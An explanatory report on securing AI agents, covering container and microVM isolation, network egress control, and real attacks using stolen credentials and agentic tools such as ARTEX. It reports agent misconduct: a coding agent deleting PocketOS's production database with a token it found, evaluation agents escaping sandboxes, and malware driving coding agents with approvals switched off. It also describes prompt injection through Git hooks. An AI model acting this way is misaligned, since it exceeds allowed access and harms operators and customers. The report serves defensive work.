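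Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, and Docker gives a container fourteen of them by default. An operator can add others, such as the seemingly harmless power to administer the network. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a kernel flaw, found by the security firm XBOW's AI system, that let anyone with system-wide network-administration powers become root. Until the kernel's developers fixed the flaw in July 2026, adding that capability to a container exposed it to the flaw.

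Host networking puts the container on the machine's own network connection. The container can then reach services that accept connections only from the same machine, which developers often leave without a password. Rules written for the container's own network also stop applying. People use host networking because ports (the numbered openings through which programs accept connections) simply work. In a survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), 8 of the 33 current or former sandbox users had trouble with ports and networking, one of the two most common complaints.

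Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, normally places a token in each container that lets the program inside send instructions to Kubernetes. Most agents never need this token, and setting automountServiceAccountToken to false keeps it out of the container. What an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on the permissions of its service account. A new account can do very little, but if a team adds permissions to the default account for one program, every other program using that account gets them too. An agent that manages containers should have its own service account.

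The container's network rules should block the metadata address, which gives cloud credentials to programs on the machine. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can also require the newer version of the metadata service and limit its replies to one network hop. The replies then can't reach a container on its own network, which is one hop further away, but they still reach a container that uses host networking. The machine's cloud role should also have few permissions, because somebody may later loosen the network rule.

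The support agent at Maya's company needs none of these eight settings. It only has to reach its model provider and its tool servers, so the company can use the safe values without losing any function. Coding agents are harder to isolate because building software involves installing packages and running other people's code.

### Flaws that correct settings did not prevent

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use a program called runc by default to start containers. In November 2025 its maintainers published three flaws that let a container break out completely. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that all three require a container with custom mount settings, which an image's build recipe can contain. The flaws therefore posed little risk to a company that runs only images it has reviewed, but much more to an agent that builds whatever recipe it finds in an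 unfamiliar repository.

For two of the flaws, user namespaces or an ordinary user inside the container would have blocked the attack. For the third, Sarai recommends rootless containers, where the runtime itself runs without root's powers, and expects them to stop most of the harmful writes. AppArmor and SELinux, two systems of extra access rules for Linux, are less useful. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that looks after Kubernetes, lists them as a partial help. They do help against single flaws, but Sarai points out that the third flaw can bypass both, so an attacker who combines the flaws gets past them.

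The full fix was to update runc to 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3. Each flaw scored 7.3 out of 10 for runc itself, but Sarai notes that the score for Docker or Kubernetes would probably be much higher. One reason, according to CNCF, is that on Kubernetes an attacker who escapes from one container may gain control of all the others on that machine, and possibly the whole cluster.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors, had a worse flaw in the same year. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious image could take full control of the host, because a highly privileged helper program on the host took some of its settings from the image. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Wiz calls the cause a subtle misconfiguration, but it counts as a software flaw because the mistake was in NVIDIA's software, not in the operator's choices. NVIDIA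 fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025, and operators who could not update could switch off one optional feature.

The attack came inside the container image, so it worked even on machines that couldn't be reached from the internet. It was most dangerous for cloud services that run several customers' containers on shared GPU machines. Wiz, which sells cloud security, concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that anyone who hosts several customers should add another, such as virtualization. Wiz has good evidence for this, since it had already used similar flaws to reach customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean.

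Both of those cases needed a hostile image, but Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026, needed only a program running in an ordinary container. It let that program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which the host and the other containers also read. Docker (2026) says that it required no privileges beyond the defaults and affected unpatched kernels back to 2017. Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431* reports that by 1 May the flaw was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

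Docker's repair shows how hard it is to filter system calls from outside the kernel. Docker first blocked the calls that led to the faulty code, but this broke many 32-bit programs that still use one of them, an old call, for all their networking. It then restored that call and used AppArmor and SELinux to block the dangerous operation itself. That works only on hosts where one of the two is active, so Docker still describes the kernel update as the real fix. Ubuntu had not released that update by 27 May, four weeks after the disclosure.

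More such flaws are likely. The security firm Depthfirst, quoted by Cybernews, counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by October and said containers are no longer a security boundary. The count exaggerates the danger, because the kernel project assigns a CVE number to almost any fix that might matter for security, and most of these bugs probably wouldn't let an attacker out of a container. But one that does is enough to break the isolation, and AI tools are now finding them in code that few people read.

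### gVisor and microVMs

Two common ways to isolate an agent further from the host's kernel are gVisor and microVMs. Google's gVisor intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, so the agent's code has much less direct contact with the real kernel. A microVM goes further by giving the agent its own kernel. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine, or the parts of the host that serve it. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below full virtualization because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system.

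| | Plain container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | The host's | A substitute that still depends on the host's | Its own |
| Start-up in one 2025 test | 0.57 seconds | 0.68 seconds | 1.9 seconds (Kata Containers), 2.4 seconds (Firecracker) |
| Cost while running | Very low | Slower file reads and new connections | Memory for a second kernel |
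| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux programs | Fewer, because some system calls are missing | Nearly all Linux programs, if the host supports virtualization |

The start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, Edera, so its figures for rivals deserve some caution. The times cover everything from starting the virtual machine to running the container. *Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, the figure people usually quote, but that excludes the steps after boot.

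*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and roughly 20 to 40% to the time needed to read files sequentially. It calls this acceptable because an agent waits between half a second and three seconds for each model reply. That reasoning is fair for an agent that mostly calls other services, but less convincing for a coding agent, which may search thousands of files or compile a large program between replies. *Sandlock* (2026) also notes that gVisor has compatibility and speed problems with some build tools, which coding agents use constantly.

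Compared with the model's reply time, a two-second start seems short if the agent keeps one microVM for a whole session, but long if it gets a fresh environment for every command. *Sandlock* gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python call, which would take less time than starting a container. It instead confines ordinary processes with rules built into Linux. These processes are designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, but they share the host's kernel.

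A separate kernel also keeps other programs on the same host from slowing an agent down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program for 80 minutes and started another memory-hungry program beside it every ten minutes, up to seven. In plain containers and under gVisor, the first program slowed as others were added. Under Firecracker, it was slower just after starting, but then its speed stayed steady.

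On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine because those systems have no Linux kernel. The containers normally share one virtual machine, so an attacker can still use a kernel flaw to move from one container to another. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) found that containers start 2.69 times more slowly in this setup than directly on Linux.

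MicroVMs have flaws too. In October 2026 the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the host kernel's networking code that handles packets from virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that it let a program inside the live sandboxes of Vercel, a hosting company, read the host's memory. Yibelo later turned it into a full escape from Firecracker in a laboratory. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that he ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that strips its privileges, which is not how a company should run it. Amazon said its own services were not affected.

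Companies that run their own microVMs have to update the host's kernel and restart the host, because nothing inside the microVM can fix the problem. They should also check that the jailer is on, since switching it off removes a barrier that would have limited this attack.

A microVM is worth the overhead for an agent that runs commands and reads text from outsiders, because a flaw like Copy Fail would expose only the agent's own kernel, unlike in a container. A program like Maya's support agent, which calls a few fixed tools and runs no code of its own, can reasonably stay in a container with the safe settings and timely updates. Docker, which sells microVM sandboxes, accepts a hardened container as an alternative in its checklist.

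Of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so. Most of those 35 said they had never considered it. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own network and university forums and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of them worked in security, so the share using a sandbox may well be lower among ordinary developers.

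### What a microVM still shares

A microVM separates the agent from the host's kernel, but the agent's work still has to leave the VM. With Docker Sandboxes, the agent and the developer usually share a project folder, and each immediately sees the other's changes.

Some of those files are programs that the developer's computer runs later, outside the microVM. Docker lists Git hooks, which run when somebody commits or pushes code, and build files, which run when somebody compiles the project. It also lists editor settings, which can start tasks when somebody opens the project, and coding agents' settings, which can contain start-up commands. If a hidden instruction makes the agent add a line to a Git hook, that line runs on the developer's computer, with the developer's own rights, at the next commit. Git's usual list of changes doesn't include hooks, so even a careful reviewer can miss the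 added line.

In July 2026 the security firm Pillar published a series of escapes from the sandboxes of four coding agents. According to Docker, the sandbox itself worked in each case, and the escape happened when a tool outside the sandbox used a file written inside it.

In clone mode, Docker Sandboxes instead gives the agent a private copy of the repository. The agent cannot change the original, and its edits reach the developer's computer only when the developer fetches them. This is the better setting for unfamiliar code, but the agent can still read the original folder inside the microVM, including files that Git ignores, such as a .env file. A developer who doesn't need to share any files can start a sandbox with no project folder.

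Sandboxes on the same computer can also share a store of skills. This lets an agent improve a skill and use it again the next day, but an agent misled in one sandbox can alter a skill that another agent later follows. Docker says that sharing the store puts all participating sandboxes inside the same trust boundary, even those that can only read it.

Docker's page on sandbox security describes the store as read-only by default, but a diagram on the same page and a blog post from August describe it as read-write. The default has probably changed. Existing sandboxes keep their old setting until somebody recreates them, so a team should check each one and turn the store off for work on untrusted code.

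Tool servers can also weaken the isolation. With Docker Sandboxes, a local MCP server that the developer registers runs on the host, outside the microVM and with the host's permissions. If that server can read any file on the laptop, so can the agent that uses it, even if the microVM blocks direct access. Programs in the sandbox can also write to the developer's clipboard, though not read it, and Docker advises checking the text before pasting.

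### Where the agent may connect

An agent that has read a secret or a customer's record can do little harm with the data if it can't send it anywhere. Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. The safe default is to block every address except those the work needs. A list of forbidden addresses is much weaker, because an attacker can always register a new address.

The rules have to cover every kind of traffic, because a sandbox that filters only web traffic leaves the other routes open. Most agents use HTTP, the protocol of the web, and a proxy can check each request. For a direct database login or an SSH connection, the rules can usually match only the address and port. Docker sends all outgoing TCP connections, the type that both HTTP and SSH use, through a proxy on the host. It blocks ICMP, which carries network test messages, and it disables UDP, a simpler way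 of sending data, by default.

Name lookups are an easily forgotten way for data to leave a sandbox. Before a program can contact github.com, it has to look up the numeric address behind the name. The request normally passes through other servers to one that belongs to the name's owner. A program can therefore send data to an outsider by putting it in the name it looks up, even if the rules would block any connection to the outsider's address. The sandbox should have its own lookup service that answers only for approved names, as Docker's does. In Prasakis's comparison of five Mac sandboxes, including his own, only Docker's showed users which names the sandbox had looked up.

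An entry on the approved list can still be too broad. Docker's default list includes every address under googleapis.com, which covers many Google services besides its AI models, including storage that anybody can rent. Docker warns that refusing everything and then approving a long list comes close to approving everything. The University of Cambridge recommends keeping the list short by looking up blocked requests in the log and approving an address only if the project needs it. An organisation can also set the rules centrally, so that a developer cannot locally approve an address the organisation has refused.

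The hardest addresses to judge are those that accept data from anyone. The support agent needs GitHub to file bugs, but anybody can open a GitHub account and create a repository. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to post the customer list in a stranger's repository, the filter allows the connection because it goes to an approved address. daily.dev's *The untrusted autonomous workload and AI sandboxes*, a summary of a Docker blog post, notes that Docker acknowledges this limit of domain filtering. The model provider's address has the same problem because it accepts requests that carry other people's keys.

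Finer rules close part of this gap. *Sandlock* can filter by request type and path (the part of a web address after the domain), so it could let the support agent post only to the billing software's issues. A proxy that adds credentials can also refuse any request that already carries a different key, so data sent to GitHub or the model provider can reach only the company's own account.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the internet through a service on their sandbox's approved list, according to GitLab (2026). Teams usually judge each approved service by what data could leave through it. They also need to consider what the service itself can reach, because an agent that takes it over gains its connections and permissions.

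Each approved service therefore needs hardening, just as the sandbox does. Many companies, for example, run a package server so that their build machines can fetch software without direct internet access. The server has to connect to the internet, and the agent has to connect to the server. The company should install the server's updates promptly and give the agent a login that can only download. The server should be able to contact only the few public registries it copies from, and its log should be stored where neither the agent nor the server can alter it.

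## Which of these weaknesses have real attacks used?

Since August 2025, investigators have described several real attacks on the systems that agents depend on, in enough detail to trace each one from the first credential to the loss. In most of them, the attacker logged in with a working credential.

### The Nx package

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, an open-source software build tool that developers install from npm. Nx's maintainers reported that the attacker had stolen the project's npm publishing token through a flaw in its automated GitHub workflows, so the first credential came from a build system. The Japanese technology site @IT describes what happened next, based on an analysis by Docker.

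1. A developer or build server installed the package, and a script inside it ran as soon as the installation finished.

2. The script looked for coding agents that the developer had already logged in to, such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started them with their approval prompts switched off and had them list files likely to contain keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets.

3. The script posted the collected files in a new public repository under the developer's own GitHub account, using the GitHub login already on the machine.

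4. With GitHub tokens from the stolen data, the attacker made some victims' private repositories public. This exposed secrets that had never been on the developers' computers.

GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets leaked from 1,079 repositories in the attack, but that figure doesn't measure how many were later used. The script's design is well established because its code is public, but how often the agents complied can't be determined from the code.

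Everything after the installation ran with the developer's permissions, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the computer's software. A researcher quoted in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* calls this an evolution of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs that are already installed. The agents were convenient but not necessary, since the Shai-Hulud 2 worm collected credentials with an ordinary scanner three months later.

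Confining coding agents to a sandboxed workspace, as Docker recommends, would have given limited protection by itself, because the script ran on the developer's machine and could have searched the files without an agent. Installing the package inside the sandbox, away from the home folder and the GitHub login, would have stopped the attack. Nx could have stopped it earlier by publishing through a workload identity, which would have left no long-lived publishing token to steal.

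### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies use it to talk to visitors on their websites and connect it through OAuth to other systems, often Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift stores the tokens for these connections, so one break-in at Drift could expose many companies' records.

According to findings by the security firm Mandiant, which Salesloft published, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud account and took customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft did not say how the attacker got into GitHub, or whether something in the code gave access to the cloud account. It may have, since repositories often contain cloud keys, but that is a guess.

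Google's threat intelligence team reported that from 8 to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker then searched the data for Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake, so Google concluded that the main aim was to collect more credentials. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

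Support records are a good place to look for credentials because customers paste keys into them when asking for help. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 API tokens for its own platform in the stolen data. It replaced them all and reported no suspicious activity linked to them.

A careful OAuth login would not have prevented this theft, because the tokens were genuine and each company had approved the connection for a legitimate purpose. Entro's *Attackers Stopped Hacking Apps in 2025* compares a third-party OAuth application to a non-human identity with persistent access. Entro sells protection for such identities, but the comparison fits Drift well. Its tokens kept working until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began.

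Okta reported that an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. This control works well for a service that always connects from the same few servers. Narrower scopes would also have reduced the loss at companies that had let Drift read more than it needed.

### A client secret on public GitHub

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks.

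Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. In one intrusion, an agent found a client secret in a public repository, the same kind of credential that Maya's agent program uses to prove its identity. The agent then logged in to Entra ID as the application's service principal, which is the application's identity there. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault.

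Attackers took vault secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services across the campaign, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Each can be used to start another attack chain.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure describes one observed case, not an average. It also counts from the start of the search, not from when the secret was published, which may have been months earlier. The figure shows how quickly an attacker can use a leaked secret once they start looking for it. It cannot confirm GitGuardian's claim, in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, that the time between a leak and its first abuse has shrunk.

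Reports also disagree about which software was used. GitGuardian places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft linked this intrusion only to agentic tools in general. The evidence that an agent was making decisions is also indirect. A batch of requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface, and about 28 seconds later requests using the right version succeeded. GitGuardian presents this as an agent adapting without human help. According to Infobae, Microsoft treats such sequences as indications. That is more careful, because an ordinary script can also try one version after another.

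Revoking the client secret when it leaked would have prevented the attacker from logging in with it. Microsoft recommends replacing such secrets with managed identities, its form of workload identity. If the application had needed only one entry in the vault, restricting its read access to that entry would have limited the loss.

GitGuardian also tested how easily an agent finds such secrets. It planted nine credentials in the configuration files, commit history and side branches of a simulated repository, then pointed a version of ARTEX without a secret scanner at it. Some prompts mentioned exposed secrets, and others asked only for a security assessment. In every run where the agent investigated, it began looking within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine. It even recovered an Amazon key that the next commit had removed.

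GitGuardian does not say how many runs there were or how often the agent failed to investigate. A small repository with nine planted secrets is also much easier to search than all of GitHub. The result is still believable, because the agent needed only standard developer tools for reading old versions of files.

The model in the test declined to use the credentials, but that is limited reassurance because attackers choose their models. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attackers' installations the FBI analysed. The FBI attributes this partly to the models' low cost and to a lack of observable guardrails when an operator presents the work as penetration testing.

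According to a commentary in SC Media, Google's Gemini used working credentials from public repositories in two of three cases during a May 2026 test that reached real companies.

### A supplier's applications

Attackers also used ARTEX in an attack that resembles the Drift theft. ConnectWise sells a backup service that connects to its customers' Microsoft 365 systems through application identities, so that nobody has to approve each backup. The attackers obtained credentials for ConnectWise's applications and tried them on the customers' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the compromise to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state.

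News reports differ on how far the attackers got. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud). But the FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) describes "attempted authentication" against that many tenants. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* also gives the figure as a count of attempts. It adds that Microsoft found further activity in some of the tenants, including new credentials and changed permissions.

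Help Net Security reports that another group, which the security firm CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside only nine of them.

ConnectWise disabled its connections, but it could not check what the intruders had changed in each customer's tenant. An attacker who has added a credential to another application can keep using that credential after the supplier's access ends, so customers had to search their own tenants for new credentials and permissions. They could have limited the damage by not allowing the backup application to create credentials or change permissions, if the service worked without those rights.

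### When the stolen identity had wide permissions

In another Azure attack, permissions largely determined the damage. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes how the group Storm-3168 used two service principals. One explored the victim's cloud account for about 15 and a half hours. The other attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. The victim lost most of the targeted storage accounts and a key vault.

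The second service principal already had roles that allowed it to delete these resources. Deletion locks, which block removal whatever the user's role, saved some of the data. An attempt to delete databases failed because the request used an unsupported version of the interface. The agent in the Key Vault case overcame an error of this kind in 28 seconds.

The client secret of one service principal had appeared in a public GitHub issue, but Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker used it to get in. Microsoft infers from the timing, the overlapping use of tokens and the division of tasks that the attack was automated. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that a language model chose the steps.

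@IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した* (2026) reports that Storm-2949, a group that Microsoft described in May 2026, posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to approve a login prompt, which let the group reset their passwords and take over their accounts. One account had owner rights over a key vault. The attackers changed the vault's access settings and read its secrets, including database connection details. Microsoft believes they then used these secrets to get into the production web application, which they had earlier failed to enter directly.

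Phishing-resistant login methods would have stopped the attack at the start, and removing the employee's owner rights over the vault would have stopped it later. Limited permissions did block one step. According to Microsoft (2026), the attackers tried to add their own credentials to a service principal so that they could return without the stolen accounts, but the account they were using lacked the rights.

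Attackers can also reuse stolen credentials if nobody replaces them. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes a June 2026 attack that planted malicious code in 73 of Microsoft's repositories. Two outside groups that track malicious code concluded that the attacker had reused build secrets stolen in May, which Microsoft had apparently never rotated. Microsoft confirmed only that it had removed repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content. If the groups are right, rotating the secrets in May would have prevented the June attack.

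### Why stolen credentials appear more often than container escapes

Attackers can also exploit a badly configured container without breaking out of it. Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious npm packages whose names resembled those of popular ones. The packages looked for HashiCorp Vault tokens, a kind of first credential, requested credentials from Amazon's metadata address, and took the ones Amazon's container service gives to running programs. The metadata requests also worked with the newer version of the service because they came from a program already running on the machine.

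| Weakness | Use in these attacks |
|---|---|
| Secrets in public code | The Key Vault case, and possibly Storm-3168 |
| Credentials on developers' machines and build servers | Nx, Shai-Hulud 2 and the lookalike npm packages |
| Stolen OAuth tokens or application identities | Salesloft Drift and ConnectWise |
| Permissions wider than the task | Storm-3168 and Storm-2949 |
| Stolen secrets left unchanged | Microsoft's repositories, according to outside researchers |
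| Flaws in a tool server's OAuth login | None |
| First credentials for a vault | The lookalike npm packages searched for them |
| Cloud metadata address | Used by the lookalike npm packages, and tried by Storm-2949 |
| Escape from a container | None |

The last row doesn't rule out attackers escaping from containers. Attackers have exploited the Copy Fail kernel flaw, although the US government's listing of it doesn't show whether anyone used it to leave a container. Agents have also escaped sandboxes during tests. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, and in November the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped an isolated test environment and breached one of WorkOS's internal sales applications. WorkOS called the contact unintended, but its statement doesn't explain how the agent got out.

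Much of the pattern probably reflects attackers' choices. They can find many working secrets on GitHub for free and use them without exploiting a software flaw. They also use the new tools in familiar ways. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes groups using ARTEX to speed up their existing work, including credential attacks and the exploitation of web applications. Google's researchers, quoted by CyberInsider, have not seen attackers fully automate finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real targets.

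Many agents also have no sandbox to escape from. Most of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's small survey worked without one. The Nx script could read a developer's home folder because no sandbox isolated it. If more companies put their agents in containers, sandbox escapes will become more useful to attackers.

The pattern also depends on which attacks get reported. Microsoft reported many of these cases, and it runs the identity provider and the cloud where the stolen credentials were used, so it can see a strange login much more easily than a kernel exploit inside a customer's container. GitGuardian finds leaked secrets because it looks for them. An intruder who escapes from a container may control the host and be able to alter its logs, so the victim may see only the later logins with credentials stolen from that machine.

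Noisy attacks are also easier to catch. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that in one attempt to guess Microsoft 365 passwords, Storm-0940 caused more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and warns that later tools may not. Some credential thefts go unnoticed because a login with a valid secret can look like an application doing its normal work.

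The published cases support the claim that attackers regularly use stolen credentials, but they aren't enough to calculate a reliable ratio of credential thefts to container escapes. Nobody knows how many attacks of either kind went unnoticed, and several accounts, including those from 1Password and Salesloft, don't explain how the attacker first got in. Any of these attacks could have begun with a stolen password, a software flaw or an employee's mistake.

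## What should a team fix first, and how can it check the result?

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides online software to car businesses. According to GitGuardian, the agent (Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor) hit a login error in a test environment and set out to fix it. In an unrelated file it found a token created to manage web domains at Railway, the hosting provider. The token also permitted deletion, and Railway carried out the agent's deletion request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume as the database.

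The PocketOS loss did not involve an attacker. A token with narrower permissions, or one kept out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the loss, and separate backups would have made it recoverable. Most teams have several such weaknesses and cannot fix them all at once, so they have to decide which to fix first.

### What the guidance covers

The published guidance agrees that an agent should have narrow access that expires soon. It is much less specific about where to start.

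OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December. The first three risks are hijacking of the agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. OWASP's list for MCP, still in beta in November 2026, begins with exposed tokens and includes "shadow" servers, which staff set up for an experiment without telling anyone responsible for security. Both lists can help a team spot a neglected risk, but a risk's rank doesn't indicate how much work it takes to fix. For identity abuse, a summary by the security vendor Aikido suggests short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a policy check on every action and a separate identity for each agent.

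NIST does not yet offer full practical instructions. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and list standards that might help. They leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has published a summary of them but had no practice guide by November 2026. NIST gives more direct advice in its blog post, where it says organisations can already use narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one audience.

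The broadest guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It contains more than a hundred recommendations but doesn't rank them or give settings for particular products. Its most demanding advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out Maya's support agent, which reads customers' payment records. Many companies will ignore this because they want the agent to look up records. The agencies' advice on phased deployment is easier to follow. Maya's company could start with an agent that drafts bug reports from a description she types, and connect the database once staff know how the agent behaves. The agencies also suggest considering simpler tools, and an ordinary search page may be enough to find out whether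 a customer paid twice.

Vendors give more practical advice, but each concentrates on the problem its own product addresses. GitGuardian advises first finding the credentials an agent can reach. HashiCorp's *Zero trust for agentic systems* recommends a vault, and Docker calls isolation the change with the highest impact and lowest friction.

| Guidance | Most useful for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
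| OWASP's lists | Finding neglected risks | Which fix to make first |
| NIST | Choosing standards | Settings, and agents from outside the organisation |
| The six cyber agencies | Deciding what an agent may do and who approves it | Priorities and product settings |
| GitGuardian | Choosing a type of credential | Container and network settings |
| HashiCorp | Short-lived credentials and audit records | What to do if an attacker gets into the vault |
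| Docker | Isolating agents that run code | How to set up OAuth or a vault |

### Choosing a type of credential

GitGuardian recommends the following order of preference for programs that connect to other services.

1. Workload identity is best for programs on a cloud platform, because nobody has to store a long-lived credential in code or configuration.

2. Short-lived OAuth tokens suit online services from other companies. GitGuardian recommends a separate application registration for each connection and only the scopes it needs. Its reason is that OAuth assumes a client with predictable behaviour, which an agent may not have, so the scopes have to limit the damage.

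3. Dynamic secrets from a vault suit databases and internal systems, because nobody has to write the credential into the application.

4. API keys are for services that accept nothing else. Each connection should have its own key, with the shortest reasonable lifetime, and the team should store it in a vault and watch for leaks.

GitGuardian rejects credentials written into source code altogether, partly because a coding agent may copy the pattern from existing files into new ones.

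The order is sound, but the type of service often determines the choice. If a database accepts only a username and password, the vault is the best available option even though it ranks third. The options can also be combined. For example, a program can use its workload identity to log in to the vault and then collect a dynamic secret. Maya's company would probably use all four: a workload identity for the agent program, an OAuth token that names Maya, a dynamic login for the database, and an API key for the model provider, which could stay in a credential-injecting proxy.

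### Approval prompts or isolation?

Docker argues that permission prompts are not a security control. They slow the agent down, and developers either approve everything by reflex or stop using it. Inside an isolated environment, the agent can work freely without endangering the rest of the computer. NIST also warns about consent fatigue, which it compares to attacks in which thieves keep sending a person login prompts until the person approves one to stop the prompts.

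The six agencies disagree when an action has serious consequences. They want a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Isolation would not have protected PocketOS if the token had been inside the sandbox and Railway had been an approved address.

An agent might get around a list of permitted or forbidden commands, because there are usually several ways to do the same thing. If it may not run a deletion command, it might write a script that has the same effect. The agencies still include deny lists among their guardrails. In the PocketOS case, the rule that the model quoted afterwards forbade destructive Git commands, but the deletion was a request to Railway's API, so the rule arguably didn't cover it. GitGuardian treats such instructions as reminders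 and recommends putting the limit in the token, the tool or the service.

Isolation works better than approval for the hundreds of small steps in which an agent reads files and runs tests, because nobody can review them all carefully. Approval is better for a few irreversible actions, provided the service or tool server enforces it.

### Is one central vault safer?

HashiCorp argues for a central vault because scattered credentials have no common owner, expiry date or record of use. With one vault, a company can apply the same policy everywhere, log who accessed each secret and replace long-lived passwords with logins that last minutes. If one of these logins leaks, a thief has minutes to use it instead of months.

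However, an attacker who gets into a central vault may find everything in one place, as happened in the five-minute ARTEX theft from an Azure vault. The vault can also fail, which stops every agent that depends on it.

A single vault service is still the better choice for most companies, because the alternative is usually dozens of copies of secrets in files that nobody monitors. The main danger is identities that can read the whole vault, so production secrets need separate administrators as well as narrow policies. A company with very sensitive systems, such as payments, could run a second vault for them. That would cost more to maintain, but a mistake in the policies for support agents could no longer expose the payment system.

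### Whose identity should an agent use?

HashiCorp recommends tokens that combine the user's and agent's identities, so that the agent can't exceed the user's permissions and the records link each action to a person.

Docker and the six agencies emphasise giving each agent a separate identity. Docker is mainly concerned that an agent using a developer's token has all of that developer's permissions. The agencies want each agent to have its own keys and an entry in a registry, and they want services to refuse unregistered agents. The company can then switch off one agent without affecting its user or the other agents.

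A vault should check both the agent's permissions and the user's, because neither identity is enough alone. If the user is an administrator, for example, the user's permissions hardly limit the agent. NIST also recommends giving the agent its own identity and binding that identity to the person who operates the agent.

An agent that runs at night, when no user is logged in, is a harder case. If it used a saved copy of somebody's token, the records would wrongly attribute its actions to that person. The agent should instead use its own identity with very few permissions, and the company should record which employee is responsible for it.

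### From a weak configuration to a hardened one

The table below starts from a deliberately poor version of the support agent that combines weaknesses from earlier sections. It ranks the fixes by how much damage they prevent relative to the effort, from most to least. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has measured these fixes against one another. The effort estimates are for a small company that already has an identity provider and a vault.

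| Setting | Before | After | Weakness removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
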